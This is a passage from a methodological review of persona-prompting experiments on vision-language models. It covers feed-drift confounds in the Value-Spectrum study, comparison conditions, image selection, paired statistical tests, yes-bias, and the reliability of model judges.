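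It can also produce a rise without any persona, if the feed drifts towards content that the model tends to find interesting anyway. Feeds do drift, as *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) shows. The study ran pairs of bots on the site in January and February 2025. In one set of runs, one bot watched videos for longer if their hashtags matched a list of interests, which included "dog", "puppy" and "petsoftiktok", while a control bot gave no video extra time. The researchers compared the play counts of the first and last 125 videos, expecting a personalised feed to contain more niche videos with fewer plays. Average play counts fell by 70% for the bots with interests and by 64% for the controls.

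A feed can therefore change a lot during an audit without any selective viewing. Play counts are only a rough proxy for content, and Mosnar and colleagues warn that a different metric can lead to completely different findings. Still, Value-Spectrum has no sessions without a persona, so we can't subtract this kind of feed drift from its results.

Feeds also differ a lot between accounts that behave alike. When two of the bots did the same things at the same time, the average overlap in hashtags between their videos was 10%, compared with about 20% within a single bot's feed. Ten trials with ten such feeds can easily give different yes-rates for reasons unrelated to the model.

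An account's viewing history may matter too. Value-Spectrum's *Setting Up* page has users log in to their TikTok, YouTube and Instagram accounts in the browser, with no instruction to create new accounts or clear the viewing history between trials. Mosnar and colleagues, by contrast, created a new account for each bot. If Li and colleagues reused accounts, a session with a fisherman's nephew persona could have started with the school videos that an earlier schoolteacher persona had watched. The first 50 videos would then be a poor baseline for the second persona, and the yes-rate might rise simply because the earlier persona's influence wore off.

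Each Value-Spectrum trial was short, at 100 videos. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), bots with an interest in gaming, food or both watched about 500 videos a day for several days. Boeker and Urman, in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022), found that the website loaded about 30 videos in advance each time they opened it. If that was still true in Li and colleagues' experiment, the model's answers could not have affected most of the first 50 videos. The first half is therefore a reasonable starting point if the account was new, but the platform has little time to react before the session ends. Much of the feed may also not respond to the model's answers, since *AutoLike* (2025) cites earlier work in which TikTok personalised only 30% to 50% of the content.

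These audits cover TikTok. Mosnar and colleagues knew of no such audits for Instagram or YouTube Shorts, so it is hard to check the suggestion that those platforms are less suited to role-playing.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) uses almost the same set-up as Value-Spectrum to study the platform's recommendation algorithm. Language models with personas scroll through a live feed of tweets and decide whether to like each one, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Value-Spectrum studies the agent instead, but a change in the yes-rate still reflects both the agent and the recommendation algorithm.

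### Topic matching

Even if a better-controlled experiment confirmed the rise and traced it to the persona, the model might only be matching the picture to words in the prompt. The Simple prompt encourages this by asking for the matching trait, and both of GPT-4o's printed reasons are about whether the picture relates to a trait.

A simple program could produce the same feedback loop by staying on any video that matched a word on a list, such as "school", "shopping" or "fries", and skipping the rest. The platform would receive a consistent signal and might well respond with more school videos, which would raise the program's yes-rate. That increase would not be evidence that the program valued benevolence or had taken on a teacher's character.

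The study has no independent check on whether the accepted videos suited the persona, because the same model chooses the videos and judges whether they fit. A model that accepted more videos as a session went on, regardless of fit, would also appear to play its role better. Under the questionnaire, CogVLM accepted 81% of the YouTube videos in both halves, and an account that lingers on four videos out of five gives a platform little information about a schoolteacher's interests.

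The browsing results also can't show a shift in Schwartz's values, because the yes answers aren't sorted by value. Li and colleagues expected a pet-owner persona to make the model watch pet-care videos for longer by making it value benevolence more, but an interest in dogs alone would have the same effect.

The questionnaire doesn't solve this problem. Its ratings of curiosity and emotional connection seem closer to a preference than a single yes or no does, but a model can give a high rating to anything that matches the persona's job or hobbies. The software saves which trait the model named for each video, so the original data could at least show how many accepted videos matched a listed trait.

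### The best case for the feed experiment

One defence of Li and colleagues is that a recommender can learn only from a consistent signal. If a model answered at random, its viewing times would not reflect its interests, and the platform would have no reason to show it more of what it accepts. A rise in that content beyond ordinary drift would therefore be evidence that the model chose consistently. In this respect the feed is a more demanding test than a single question, because the model's choices have to form a pattern that the recommender can detect.

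Mosnar and colleagues' audit supports part of this defence. They found that watching had the strongest effect on TikTok's recommendations, and that the effect grew when a bot watched a video for longer or more than once. They also requested TikTok's records for their accounts, which matched the bots' viewing almost exactly but, for most accounts, lacked the likes and follows made through the website. Li and colleagues' decision to rely on viewing time and avoid likes was therefore sensible for TikTok.

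But a feed can react to viewing that shows no consistent interest. In some of the audit's runs, bots spent extra time on randomly chosen videos. Play counts fell by only 2% for these bots and by 38% for their controls, so even random lingering may change what the platform shows. A consistent signal also need not come from the persona, since a model that favors cooking videos by default would produce one with any persona or none.

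The defence does explain why the poor Simple results are weak evidence against the personas. A model could select videos very consistently and still show no rise, because the platform didn't adapt its recommendations within 100 videos or had few suitable videos to offer. GPT-4o's yes answers on YouTube fell 4%, from 50 to 48, but the persona could still have strongly affected every answer.

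## Choosing personas, comparison conditions and images

A researcher who shows the model a fixed set of pictures instead of a live feed doesn't have to account for the platform's behavior. The meaning of a change in the yes-rate then depends on the persona text, the comparison prompts and the pictures. The persona text comes first because it determines which comparisons and pictures make sense.

### Biography, label or value statement

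The most direct persona text is a value statement. Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, used prompts such as "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power", followed by a one-sentence definition of the value. If such a prompt raises the yes-rate for pictures of power, the model can apply a named value to pictures, but this is poor evidence that personas evoke values, because the prompt already names the value. Value statements are still very useful as a check. If "you greatly value caring for others" doesn't change the answers to benevolence pictures, the pictures or the question probably can't reveal a shift in values, and a null result for a pet-owner persona would mean little.

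Value statements may also make a model follow instructions more closely in general. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared text-only models' internal activity under a value prompt and an empty prompt. Some of the activity behind value-laden answers appeared in both conditions, but the activity found only with the value prompt strengthened compliance with instructions, even in translation tasks.

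A biography leaves the model to infer the value, which is closer to Li and colleagues' claim about pet owners, but the inference can fail. Yehudai and colleagues compared value statements with a less direct method, in which the prompt contained a completed values questionnaire. They measured how closely the models' links between values and behaviour matched those in human studies. The average correlation was 0.59 with value statements and 0.42 with completed questionnaires. GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better with the questionnaire (0.68 against 0.66), while Qwen3-235B did much worse with it (0.17 against 0.56). If a biography has no effect, the reason may therefore be only that the model didn't infer the value from the facts given.

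Demographic labels, such as "a 40-year-old woman who works in a bank", test what the model associates with a group. If a label changes the model's value profile, the change could be an accurate generalisation or a stereotype, and distinguishing the two requires data from real people.

Rozen and colleagues tried all of these in their text-only study. The table shows how far each resulting map of values was from the human one.

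| Persona text | Distance from the human map |
|---|---|
| Value statement | 0.10 to 0.23 |
| Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15 to 0.75 |
| Two- or three-sentence biography written by the model | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| Title and surname | 0.12 to 0.71 |

The value statement had the best or joint best fit in 11 of 12 combinations of model and temperature. But the map shows how values vary together across 300 runs, and prompts that emphasise a different value each time create much of that variation themselves. The result therefore doesn't show that a value statement portrays any one person more accurately.

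### How wording alters the results

The same persona can produce different answers depending on how the prompt introduces it. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* with five models, using only text tasks. Based on a review of 47 papers, they chose three ways of assigning a role: "You are a Hispanic woman", "Think of a Hispanic woman", and an interview where the interviewee has already stated her gender and ethnicity. They combined these with three ways of signalling the group, which were a plain description, a form-like one ("a person of gender 'female'") and a title with a surname, such as Ms. Garcia. This gave nine prompt types, each with two phrasings. The models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios for 15 combinations of gender and ethnicity, and answered 100 survey questions for the eight combinations that had human data.

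The format strongly affected the free text. All the prompts were in English, but when Gemma-3-27B received a plain "You are" description of a Hispanic person, it wrote 36.5% of its self-descriptions in another language. The figure was 69.5% with "Think of" and zero with either the interview format or only a title and surname.

In the survey, the differences were much smaller. Lutz and colleagues measured the distance between each model's distribution of answers and that of the matching human group. Random answers would score 0.25. For OLMo-2-7B, the best model, the average distance was 0.14 with a plain description in either of the first two formats and 0.12 in the interview format. This is somewhat reassuring, because a yes-or-no question about a picture is closer to the survey than to a self-description. But Llama-3.3-70B put more than 99.9% of its probability on a single option in 88%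 of cases. If a change of wording switches a model like that from one option to another, nearly all of its repeated answers change.

Each prompt had two slightly different phrasings, such as "You are" and "Act as". The choice of phrasing had no significant effect in any of the five models on one measure of stereotyping, which compared how many distinctive words the models used for each group. Switching to the interview format or to surnames had a significant effect on this measure in all five. Researchers should therefore vary the format as well as the wording, because replacing a few words is a weak test of robustness.

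For tasks with images, the nearest evidence comes from Shin's *Persona Lenses*, in which each persona is a sentence of 22 or 23 attributes. Shin changed traits that shouldn't affect where a reader looks, such as sleep schedule or a taste for knitting. The two-step prompt, in which the model first writes down what the persona would look at, made the persona more effective but also made the model more sensitive to these irrelevant details. In 12 of 15 tests, the changes shifted the gaze more than they did with the basic prompt, by 5% to 12% of the effect of an interest in sports. Swapping the order of two phrases had about as much influence.

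### What to compare the persona with

Each comparison prompt removes a different rival explanation. The persona texts in this table are invented.

| Comparison | Example | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | Only the picture and the question | The model says yes to these pictures anyway |
| Unrelated persona of equal length | "I collect stamps. I work in a bank. I grew up by the sea." | Any persona, or any extra text, changes the answers |
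| Persona with the opposite value | "I buy and sell companies. I expect to run the firm by 40." | Any persona with strong motives makes the model more eager |
| Paraphrases | The pet owner as a list, a paragraph and an interview | The effect depends on one wording |

A no-persona baseline, which Value-Spectrum's browsing sessions lacked, has to match the persona prompt in everything except the persona. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) simulated clients reading engagement letters. One revision of the letter beat another by 17.25 percentage points with personas and lost to it by 15.50 points without them. But the researchers had also assembled the persona and no-persona prompts differently, so they couldn't attribute the reversal to the personas alone.

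Model settings should also match between the persona and comparison conditions. In *Persona Prompting in Multimodal Urban Perception*, da Silva and colleagues had two VLMs judge street scenes, using extended reasoning in the persona condition. They collected baselines with and without reasoning, but only the baseline with reasoning is directly comparable to the persona results. Their baseline prompt also asked the models to answer as a neutral observer, which is arguably itself a role.

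An unrelated persona shows the effect of simply lengthening the prompt or assigning some identity. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) tested the effect of extra text on Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a financial agent, by inserting a notice that the simulation was for research. The notice worsened the model's adherence score in every case, by only 0.003 to 0.045, but the change was statistically detectable ($p=0.041$). Reminders of the agent's mandate had effects about ten times as large.

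*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used two controls for its facts about a historical figure. One replaced them with facts of the same length about subjects such as Antarctica, and the other shuffled the biographies so that the facts no longer matched the persona. The second control is especially useful for pet-owner personas because it keeps the biographical style and changes only whose life is described. In Qwen 3 8B, only the matching facts produced the effect being studied, although this depended on which layer of the network the researchers examined.

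One unrelated persona isn't enough as a control, because even trivial details can change a model's answers. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave nine text-only models a name or a favourite colour before testing them on 27 factual, reasoning and mathematics tasks. In the worst case, accuracy was almost 30 percentage points lower than with no persona. They scored each model by its worst irrelevant persona, which exaggerates the typical effect, but a researcher who happened to choose that persona as the only control would be badly misled. Using several unrelated personas shows how much the answers vary when the persona's content shouldn't matter.

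A persona with the opposite value tests the direction of the effect. If a pet owner and an ambitious dealmaker both raise the yes-rate for benevolence pictures, the model is probably just more agreeable with any persona. A baseline without a persona is still necessary, because the gap between two opposed personas doesn't show how much each one changed the rate. If the yes-rate is 50% without a persona, 52% for the pet owner and 30% for the dealmaker, the gap is 22 points, but the pet owner persona raised the rate by only two.

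A study should paraphrase the question as well as the persona. Han and colleagues wrote 100 variations of each of five templates and drew one of the 500 prompts at random for each query, so no single wording could determine their result. In a smaller study, five wordings of each persona would be enough to show whether the effect persists when the persona is reworded. With 400 pictures, three personas in five wordings each and one prompt without a persona, a single pass needs 6,400 answers.

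### Choosing the pictures

The earlier pet-owner example used four pictures to separate topic from value. A real test needs a set of pictures for each combination of the two. The benevolence pictures without animals, such as the nurse helping an old man, are the most informative, because a pet owner's biography doesn't mention anything in them. (A simple rule built from the persona's stated facts, of the kind that Chen used, would predict no change there.)

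People should decide which value a picture represents. For example, researchers can show each picture to five raters who don't know the hypothesis, ask them to choose one of the ten values or "none", and keep the picture if at least four agree. Raters guessing at random would agree that well on fewer than one picture in 250. The pictures that at least four raters mark as "none" can form the irrelevant set. This set shouldn't include pictures of power or achievement, because Schwartz's theory predicts that a more benevolent persona will like those less.

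The relevant and irrelevant sets should also look alike. If the benevolence pictures are mostly warm and bright and the others grey, a persona that changes the model's colour preferences will appear to change its values. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of spillover in text-only tests. When the researchers changed only a person's attitude to risk, the models also changed which colour of phone case they chose.

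Adding a statement that the person has no preference about colour mostly failed to stop colour from affecting choices. Ren and colleagues tested five models on 477 artificial scenarios and counted a choice as unstable if its probability moved by more than 15 percentage points. Even with this statement, between 38% and 76% of scenarios were unstable, depending on the model. In simulated investment decisions, colour labels on the brochures shifted the estimated effect of risk attitude by 25.5 points, although the models correctly reported that they had no colour preference. Balancing the colours across the two sets of pictures is therefore safer than adding a sentence to the prompt.

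Written words in a picture cause a similar problem. In *Persona Lenses*, when Shin removed the topic names from copies of the web pages, the largest model he ran himself lost about 70% of its persona effect. A shelter photograph with "RESCUE" on the wall could let the model match words and ignore the scene.

The images must also leave the model room to change its answers. GPT-4o answered yes to 86.5% of Value-Spectrum's screenshots without a persona, so no persona could have raised that rate by more than 13.5 percentage points. A pilot run can identify images that sometimes get a yes and sometimes a no. The researcher should then measure the baseline again on those images, because some will have received mixed answers in the pilot by chance.

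Finally, each value needs many pictures. A single odd picture can move the yes-rate by 20 points in a set of five, but by only two points in a set of 50. Asking more personas about the same pictures doesn't solve this. Shin's main tests each used 480 pairs of answers, but these came from 30 personas, two runs and only eight pages. One of his methods, which highlights the parts of a page that match the persona's interests, beat the basic prompt significantly in eight of nine tests. When he counted each page once, only two of those eight results remained significant. Da Silva and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging the annotations for each image, about 60,000 in total from each model, and then comparing the 50 images.

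### A paired test, worked through

In an invented example, a researcher shows a model 200 benevolence pictures, once without a persona and once with the pet-owner text. The yes-rate rises from 45% to 55%.

| | With persona: yes | With persona: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Without persona: yes** | 76 | 14 |
| **Without persona: no** | 34 | 76 |

The answer stays the same for 152 pictures. It switches to yes for 34 and to no for 14, which is a net gain of 20 pictures, or 10 percentage points. McNemar's test uses only the 48 pictures that switch. If the persona had no effect, a switch in either direction would be equally likely, so about 24 should go each way. The test statistic is

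$$\chi^2=\frac{(34-14)^2}{34+14}=\frac{400}{48}=8.33$$

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.004. An exact calculation with coin-toss probabilities gives 0.006. The 95% confidence interval for the rise runs from about 3 to 17 points.

An ordinary two-proportion test would treat the two runs as if they used different pictures. Differences between pictures would then count as noise, and the same yes-rates would give a p-value of 0.046. Pairing removes those differences by comparing each picture with itself.

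The number of pictures needed depends on the net change $d$ and on the share $s$ of pictures that switch in either direction. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% level, the usual approximation is

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{s}+0.84\sqrt{s-d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

Here $d=0.10$ and $s=0.24$, so $n$ is about 186, or roughly 190 pictures. The exact test needs slightly more. Smaller effects require many more pictures. With the same amount of switching, detecting a five-point rise would take about 750.

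The test also needs more pictures when answers switch in both directions and partly cancel out. If 25% of the pictures switched to yes and 15% to no, the net rise would still be 10 points, but the test would need about 310 pictures. Much of this switching can be random. If a model has a 0.6 probability of answering yes to a picture, its answers in two runs will differ 48% of the time, even with the same prompt. Running the no-persona prompt twice shows how much switching occurs by chance, and averaging several answers per picture reduces it. McNemar's test requires yes-or-no answers, so the researcher would compare the averages with a paired test on the differences instead, such as the Wilcoxon test that da Silva and colleagues used.

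### Subtracting the change on irrelevant pictures

A significant rise in preference for benevolence pictures could still come from a persona that raises the model's preference for all pictures. To check this, the researcher subtracts the change on irrelevant pictures from the change on relevant ones.

*Invented example.* With the pet-owner text, the yes-rate rises from 48% to 62% on benevolence pictures and from 45% to 55% on irrelevant ones.

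$$(62-48)-(55-45)=14-10=4\text{ percentage points}$$

Only 4 of the 14 points are specific to benevolence. The other 10 also appear where there is no benevolence to respond to, so reporting a 14-point effect would make the value-specific part look more than three times as large as it is.

The subtraction assumes that a general shift would be equally large in both sets, which is reasonable here because the two baselines are close. It can be badly misleading when the baselines are far apart. A rise from 45% to 55% and a rise from 90% to 93% both multiply the odds of a yes by about 1.5. If the benevolence pictures had started at 90%, the same general shift would have raised their rate by only 3 points, and subtracting the other set's 10-point rise would have suggested a 7-point drop in the model's liking for benevolence.

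A 4-point difference is also hard to distinguish from zero, because the estimate includes the random error of both changes. With 200 pictures in each set and 24% of them switching, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −5 to 13 points. Detecting a true difference of 4 points with 80% power would take roughly 2,200 pictures in each set.

A more efficient test compares benevolence pictures with power pictures, for which the theory predicts opposite changes. If the pet-owner text raised the yes-rate by 14 points on benevolence pictures and lowered it by 6 on power pictures, the difference would be 20 points, and about 90 pictures in each set would be enough. A general increase in yes answers would not explain the drop on power pictures.

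## Which kinds of answer show a persona's effect

The tests so far count yes answers, which are easy to compare but show little about how a persona changes a reply. A model can also rate a picture, choose a label for it, describe it or explain its reaction. *Persona Prompting in Multimodal Urban Perception* collected labels, descriptions and explanations in the same replies, and found that the persona affected the explanations much more than the descriptions.

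### Yes-or-no answers

Some VLMs say yes too often even when the question has a right answer. Chan, Suresh and colleagues measured this in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026), using pairs of nearly identical prompts where the right answer is yes for one and no for the other. In one benchmark, the captions in each pair differ only in word order. LLaVA-1.5 7B, an older open model, said yes 95% of the time, though yes was the right answer to half the prompts, and it answered both prompts correctly in only 7% of the pairs.

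The excess of yes answers depends on the task. On a benchmark that mostly asks about things like landmarks, films and types of scene, the same model answered yes slightly too rarely (42% of the time, when the correct rate was 50%). Chan and colleagues suggest that the model defaults to "yes" when a rough impression of the picture doesn't settle the question. If so, "Are you interested in this picture?" may be especially likely to get too many yes answers, because nothing in the picture settles it.

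*VaPR* (2025) reports the same tendency in versions of Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL. Further training on pairs of better and worse answers reduced it, and some models then answered "no" more often than "yes". A difference in how often two models answer "yes" may therefore come from their training and have little to do with their interests.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, used questions about texts instead of pictures and found that models leaned towards "no". He took legal questions with two possible answers, such as "valid" and "void", and reworded them as yes-or-no questions ("Is this clause valid?"). On the 3,394 English questions, GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times in the original wording, but gave the equivalent answer, "yes", only 1,249 times in the new wording.

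Braun's figures for "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" don't really support his conclusion that the models favour "no" whatever it means. Answering "no" to that question means choosing the first option, so based on its original answers, GPT-4o should have said no about 2,129 times. It did so 1,476 times, and the other four models also said no less often than their original answers implied. In all the English wordings, the models moved away from the first option. They may instead have favoured whichever option came first in the original question.

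A constant tendency to say yes does little harm when a researcher compares a persona with a no-persona baseline, because it affects both. But the persona may itself make the model more agreeable. One way to check is to ask the opposite question as well and combine the two yes-rates:

$$I=\frac{Y_{\text{interested}}+(100-Y_{\text{skip}})}{2}$$

In an invented example, a model without a persona says yes to "Are you interested in this picture?" for 60% of pictures and to "Would you rather skip this picture?" for 50%. With a pet-owner persona, the rates are 70% and 60%. Averaging the yes rate for the first question with the no rate for the second gives an interest of $(60+50)/2=55\%$ without the persona and $(70+40)/2=55\%$ with it, so the 10-point rise came only from a greater readiness to agree. This assumes that the readiness adds the same number of points to both questions.

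That assumption fails near 100%, where yes-rates have little room to rise. If the software gives the probabilities of "yes" and "no", a researcher can largely avoid this ceiling by comparing the underlying scores. A forced choice between two pictures also avoids it, since the model cannot accept both.

Adding a third answer option introduces a new bias. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) offered "Yes", "No" and "Maybe", and found that several kinds of model leaned towards "Maybe". Most models also favoured an option labelled C when the label had no meaning, so researchers should vary the labels and order of the options.

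### Ratings and sentiment labels

Ratings can reveal smaller changes than yes-or-no answers. If a persona raises a picture's rating from 6 to 7 out of 10, the yes-or-no answer may well stay the same. But models use rating scales differently. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026), Qwen's ratings clustered near the midpoint, while Gemini's averaged 2.66, below the human average of 3.51. Gemini still ordered the responses somewhat better. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.38 with the human ratings, compared with 0.24 for Qwen's.

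Clustered ratings make a persona's effect harder to measure than a constant bias does. If a model always rates half a point too low, subtracting its no-persona baseline removes the error. If it gives nearly everything a 3, it may also do so with every persona, and subtracting the baseline then won't reveal the persona's effect.

In *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation*, da Silva, Minetto and colleagues (2026) found that labels can also hide differences. They built 24 profiles by combining two genders, two income levels, two political orientations and three personality types. Qwen3-VL labelled 50 photographs of city scenes 50 times with each profile. Of the 60,000 planned replies, 59,708 succeeded. The five labels ran from "Negative" to "Positive" and are scored here from −2 to +2.

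Repeated replies with the same profile mostly agreed. For a given profile and picture, the most common label accounted for 87% of the replies on average, and the median was 98%. This is unsurprising at a temperature of 0.1. The profiles themselves differed much less than one might expect:

| Attribute | Average label score |
|---|---|
| Income | High −0.04, low −0.32 |
| Personality | Empathetic −0.08, analytical −0.21, pragmatic −0.25 |
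| Politics | Progressive −0.13, conservative −0.23 |
| Gender | Male −0.18, female −0.18 |

The income gap of 0.28 could come from as few as 7% of the labels switching from one end of the scale to the other. Its p-value is about $10^{-77}$, but the calculation assumes that tens of thousands of nearly identical labels for the same 50 pictures are independent evidence. The effect size is more informative, and da Silva and colleagues rightly call it modest ($r=0.071$). It may understate the persona's influence, though, because the researchers did not pair the labels by picture, so differences between pictures counted as noise.

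The model also seldom used the middle of the scale. With personas, 78% of its labels were "Positive" or "Negative", compared with 35% of the human labels. A persona that made a scene look only slightly worse would therefore often not change the label.

Without a persona, 65% to 66% of labels were extreme. Using any persona may therefore have changed the labels, even though the choice of persona mattered little. But the no-persona prompt included an instruction to be impartial, which could easily have made the labels more neutral. The no-persona labels agreed with human labels at least as well as the persona labels did.

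### Captions, tags and reasons

Besides the label, each reply contained a caption, one to five tags from a list of 593, and a one-sentence reason for the label. *Persona Prompting in Multimodal Urban Perception* analyses these parts of the Qwen3-VL replies. It adds about 60,000 replies from Gemma4, an open model from Google, generated with the same profiles, pictures and prompts. Qwen3-VL's labels and reasons come from the same replies, so any difference between them can't be due to different pictures or settings.

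To compare two captions or two reasons, the researchers turned each into a vector and calculated the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. For tags, they divided the number of shared tags by the number of distinct tags across both sets. If one reply has "Violence" and "Debris/Destruction" and another has "Abandoned" and "Debris/Destruction", the similarity is one third.

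They then put the average similarities in a table with one row and one column for each of the 24 profiles. The cells on the diagonal compare replies from the same profile, and the other cells compare replies from different profiles. The Diagonal Strength Index (DSI) is the relative gap between them:

$$DSI=\frac{\mu_D-\mu_O}{\mu_D}$$

Here $\mu_D$ is the average on the diagonal and $\mu_O$ the average elsewhere. For Qwen3-VL's captions, these were 0.8928 and 0.8719:

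$$DSI=\frac{0.8928-0.8719}{0.8928}=0.023$$

Captions from different profiles were thus only 2.3% less similar than captions from the same profile. Random variation between repeated replies tends to lower both averages by about the same factor, and dividing by $\mu_D$ cancels that factor.

| Output | Qwen3-VL | Gemma4 |
|---|---|---|
| Captions | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Tags | 11.7% | 25.1% |
| Reasons | 14.9% | 30.0% |

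The persona's effect was six to eight times as large in the reasons as in the captions. The figures for the tags come from a different measure of similarity, so they are not directly comparable with the other two.

To see which attributes mattered, the researchers compared replies that shared an attribute, such as low income, with replies that differed in it. The table gives the difference in average similarity.

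| Attribute | Captions: Qwen3-VL | Captions: Gemma4 | Reasons: Qwen3-VL | Reasons: Gemma4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic status | 0.014 | 0.021 | 0.062 | 0.101 |
| Political orientation | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Personality | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.023 | 0.063 |
| Gender | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.007 |

Economic status also had the largest effect on the tags and gender the smallest. Both findings held when the researchers compared only profiles that were identical in the other three attributes. The gender result serves as a control because changing "Male" to "Female" alters one word of the prompt, just as changing "Low income" to "High income" does. The income effect is therefore unlikely to come merely from changing a word.

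The contrast also appears at temperature zero, so random sampling doesn't explain it either. When the researchers switched a single profile from low to high income, Qwen3-VL's captions stayed exactly the same for 24 of the 50 pictures, while the reasons changed for every picture in both models. The average similarity between the two versions was 0.960 for Qwen3-VL's captions and 0.612 for its reasons. For Gemma4, the figures were 0.823 and 0.554.

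These measures don't show how the reasons differ, but a program that sorts texts by topic gave some indication. In Gemma4's replies, accidents and neglect came up more often with some low-income profiles, while peaceful scenes and architecture came up more often with some high-income ones. The program left 57% of Gemma4's reasons unsorted, so this finding is tentative.

### Why the reasons changed more

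Part of the contrast between captions and reasons probably comes from the prompt. It asked for a caption "written independently of your persona" and a reason "in YOUR voice". It also included an example answer with a neutral caption of a damaged street, followed by a complaint about "the same mess they always leave after those marches downtown". A model that follows these instructions will produce stable captions and varied reasons. A test of whether personas affect interpretation more than description would need a prompt that treats both the same way.

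The differences between attributes are harder to explain with these instructions. The prompt listed income and gender in the same way and told the model to answer as the person described, yet income changed the model's reasons far more. The extra weight on income came from the model, though it could reflect a stereotype about poor and rich people.

Reasons can also differ because they repeat words from the persona. If the reasons given under low-income profiles often include "people like me can't afford this", they will be similar whatever the judgment of the scene. The study suggests masking such words before calculating similarity. For a pet-owner persona, that would mean removing at least "dog", "pet" and "owner".

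The labels may also contribute. The requested format put the label first and the reason for it last, so replies with opposite labels will usually have quite different reasons. Comparing only replies with the same label would show whether the persona changed anything else.

The 50 repetitions all come from one prompt, so they measure how reproducible the model's text is, not how much real people with low incomes differ from one another.

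For Qwen3-VL, the no-persona reasons had a similarity of 0.550 to the average vector of all the persona reasons, while the persona reasons had a similarity of 0.564 to one another. These figures are not directly comparable. Averaging cancels out individual quirks, so a text is normally closer to the average of a group than to another single text. If the average similarity between two members of a group is $s$, a typical member's cosine similarity to the group average is about $\sqrt{s}$, which here is $\sqrt{0.564}\approx0.75$. At 0.550, the no-persona reasons were clearly outside the group, so the persona prompts may have changed the reasons more than the printed comparison suggests. The instruction to be impartial could account for some of the gap between 0.550 and 0.75.

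A changed reason is weak evidence of a changed preference. A model shown a picture of a woman washing a muddy stray might say yes without a persona because the scene is heart-warming, and yes as a pet owner because it recalls bath time at home. The persona has changed the stated reason but not the choice. Reasons are more useful for interpreting a change in choices. If a pet-owner persona raises the yes-rate for a picture of a nurse helping an old man, the reasons may mention kindness or a dog that isn't in the picture.

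### Personas as text or images, scored by a model

Similarity scores show that two answers differ, but not which one suits the persona better, so researchers often have another model decide. Broomfield, Sharma and Kumar (2025) did this in *A Thousand Words or An Image* to find out whether it matters how a model receives its persona. They used 40 personas, such as "A 35-year-old male chef from Paris", in four forms: a generated picture of the person, a model's written description of that picture, the picture with the one-line persona as separate text, and the picture with that line printed inside it.

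Five models answered 60 questions with each persona. Half of the questions were direct, such as asking for the most visited attraction in the area, and half described a situation, such as choosing music for a school reunion. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the answers on four criteria:

- **Persona consistency:** whether the answer keeps to the persona's stated attributes and doesn't reveal an AI.
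- **Linguistic habits:** whether it uses the persona's own tone, idioms and jargon.
- **Expected action:** whether the persona does what one would expect in the situation.
- **Action justification:** whether it gives convincing reasons for an action.

The scores for persona consistency, averaged over both judges, were:

| Model | Text | Picture | Picture and line | Line inside picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
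| GPT-4o | 3.44 | 3.03 | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.98 | 2.97 | 2.98 | 3.58 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 2.79 | 1.90 | 2.16 | 2.55 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 2.99 | 1.08 | 1.63 | 1.43 |
| Pixtral 12B | 2.38 | 2.77 | 2.33 | 3.59 |

The line inside the picture did best for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Pixtral, which also scored highest with it on expected action. Oddly, the same line did much worse as separate text next to the picture. The written description was best for linguistic habits in all five models, with scores of 1.79 to 2.32 against 1.25 to 1.65 for the other forms. The larger Llama model refused 76.7% of the personas that involved a picture, so its low scores on those personas mostly reflect refusals.

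Broomfield and colleagues conclude that models express personas better from text than from pictures. This is plausible, but the judges' scores are weak evidence for it. The paper describes a five-point scale in one place and a scale from 1 to 4 in another, while individual judges' averages range from 0.31 to 4.69. The judges also disagreed widely. When GPT-4o mini was given a written persona, GPT-4o scored the smaller model's answers 1.95 for consistency and Gemini scored them 4.01. GPT-4o ranked the written persona last of the four forms, while Gemini ranked it second.

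When GPT-4o judged which of its own answers was best, it picked the one from the written persona in 98.75% of cases and the one from the line inside the picture in 1.08%, although the latter had scored higher for consistency. Length may be part of the explanation, since GPT-4o's answers to written personas contained 186 different words on average, compared with 141 for the line inside the picture.

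Nine human annotators also favoured text, at 3.25 out of 4 against 2.84 for the line inside the picture. If each person rated ten answers, as the paper describes, each form got only about 22 ratings. With standard deviations near 1, a gap of 0.41 could easily be chance.

Other studies of model judges give mixed results. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1's scores correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two human annotators, close to the 0.88 correlation between the annotators themselves. In *PersonaArena* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.330, while Qwen3-32B's correlated at 0.669. A panel of several judges reached 0.683, so choosing a good judge mattered far more than adding others.

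Agreement figures can also make a judge look more reliable than it is. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), the judge's scores for dialogues matched a human annotator's exactly in 64% of cases and were within one point in 94%. But two raters who picked 3, 4 or 5 at random would be within one point of each other 78% of the time.

*PersonaEval* (2025) used a more basic test, asking models to identify which character was speaking in a dialogue, and concluded that they were "not yet 'human enough'" to judge role-play. Newer models may well do better, but *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) argues that a single overall score remains unreliable and that judges should score aspects such as stance and style separately.

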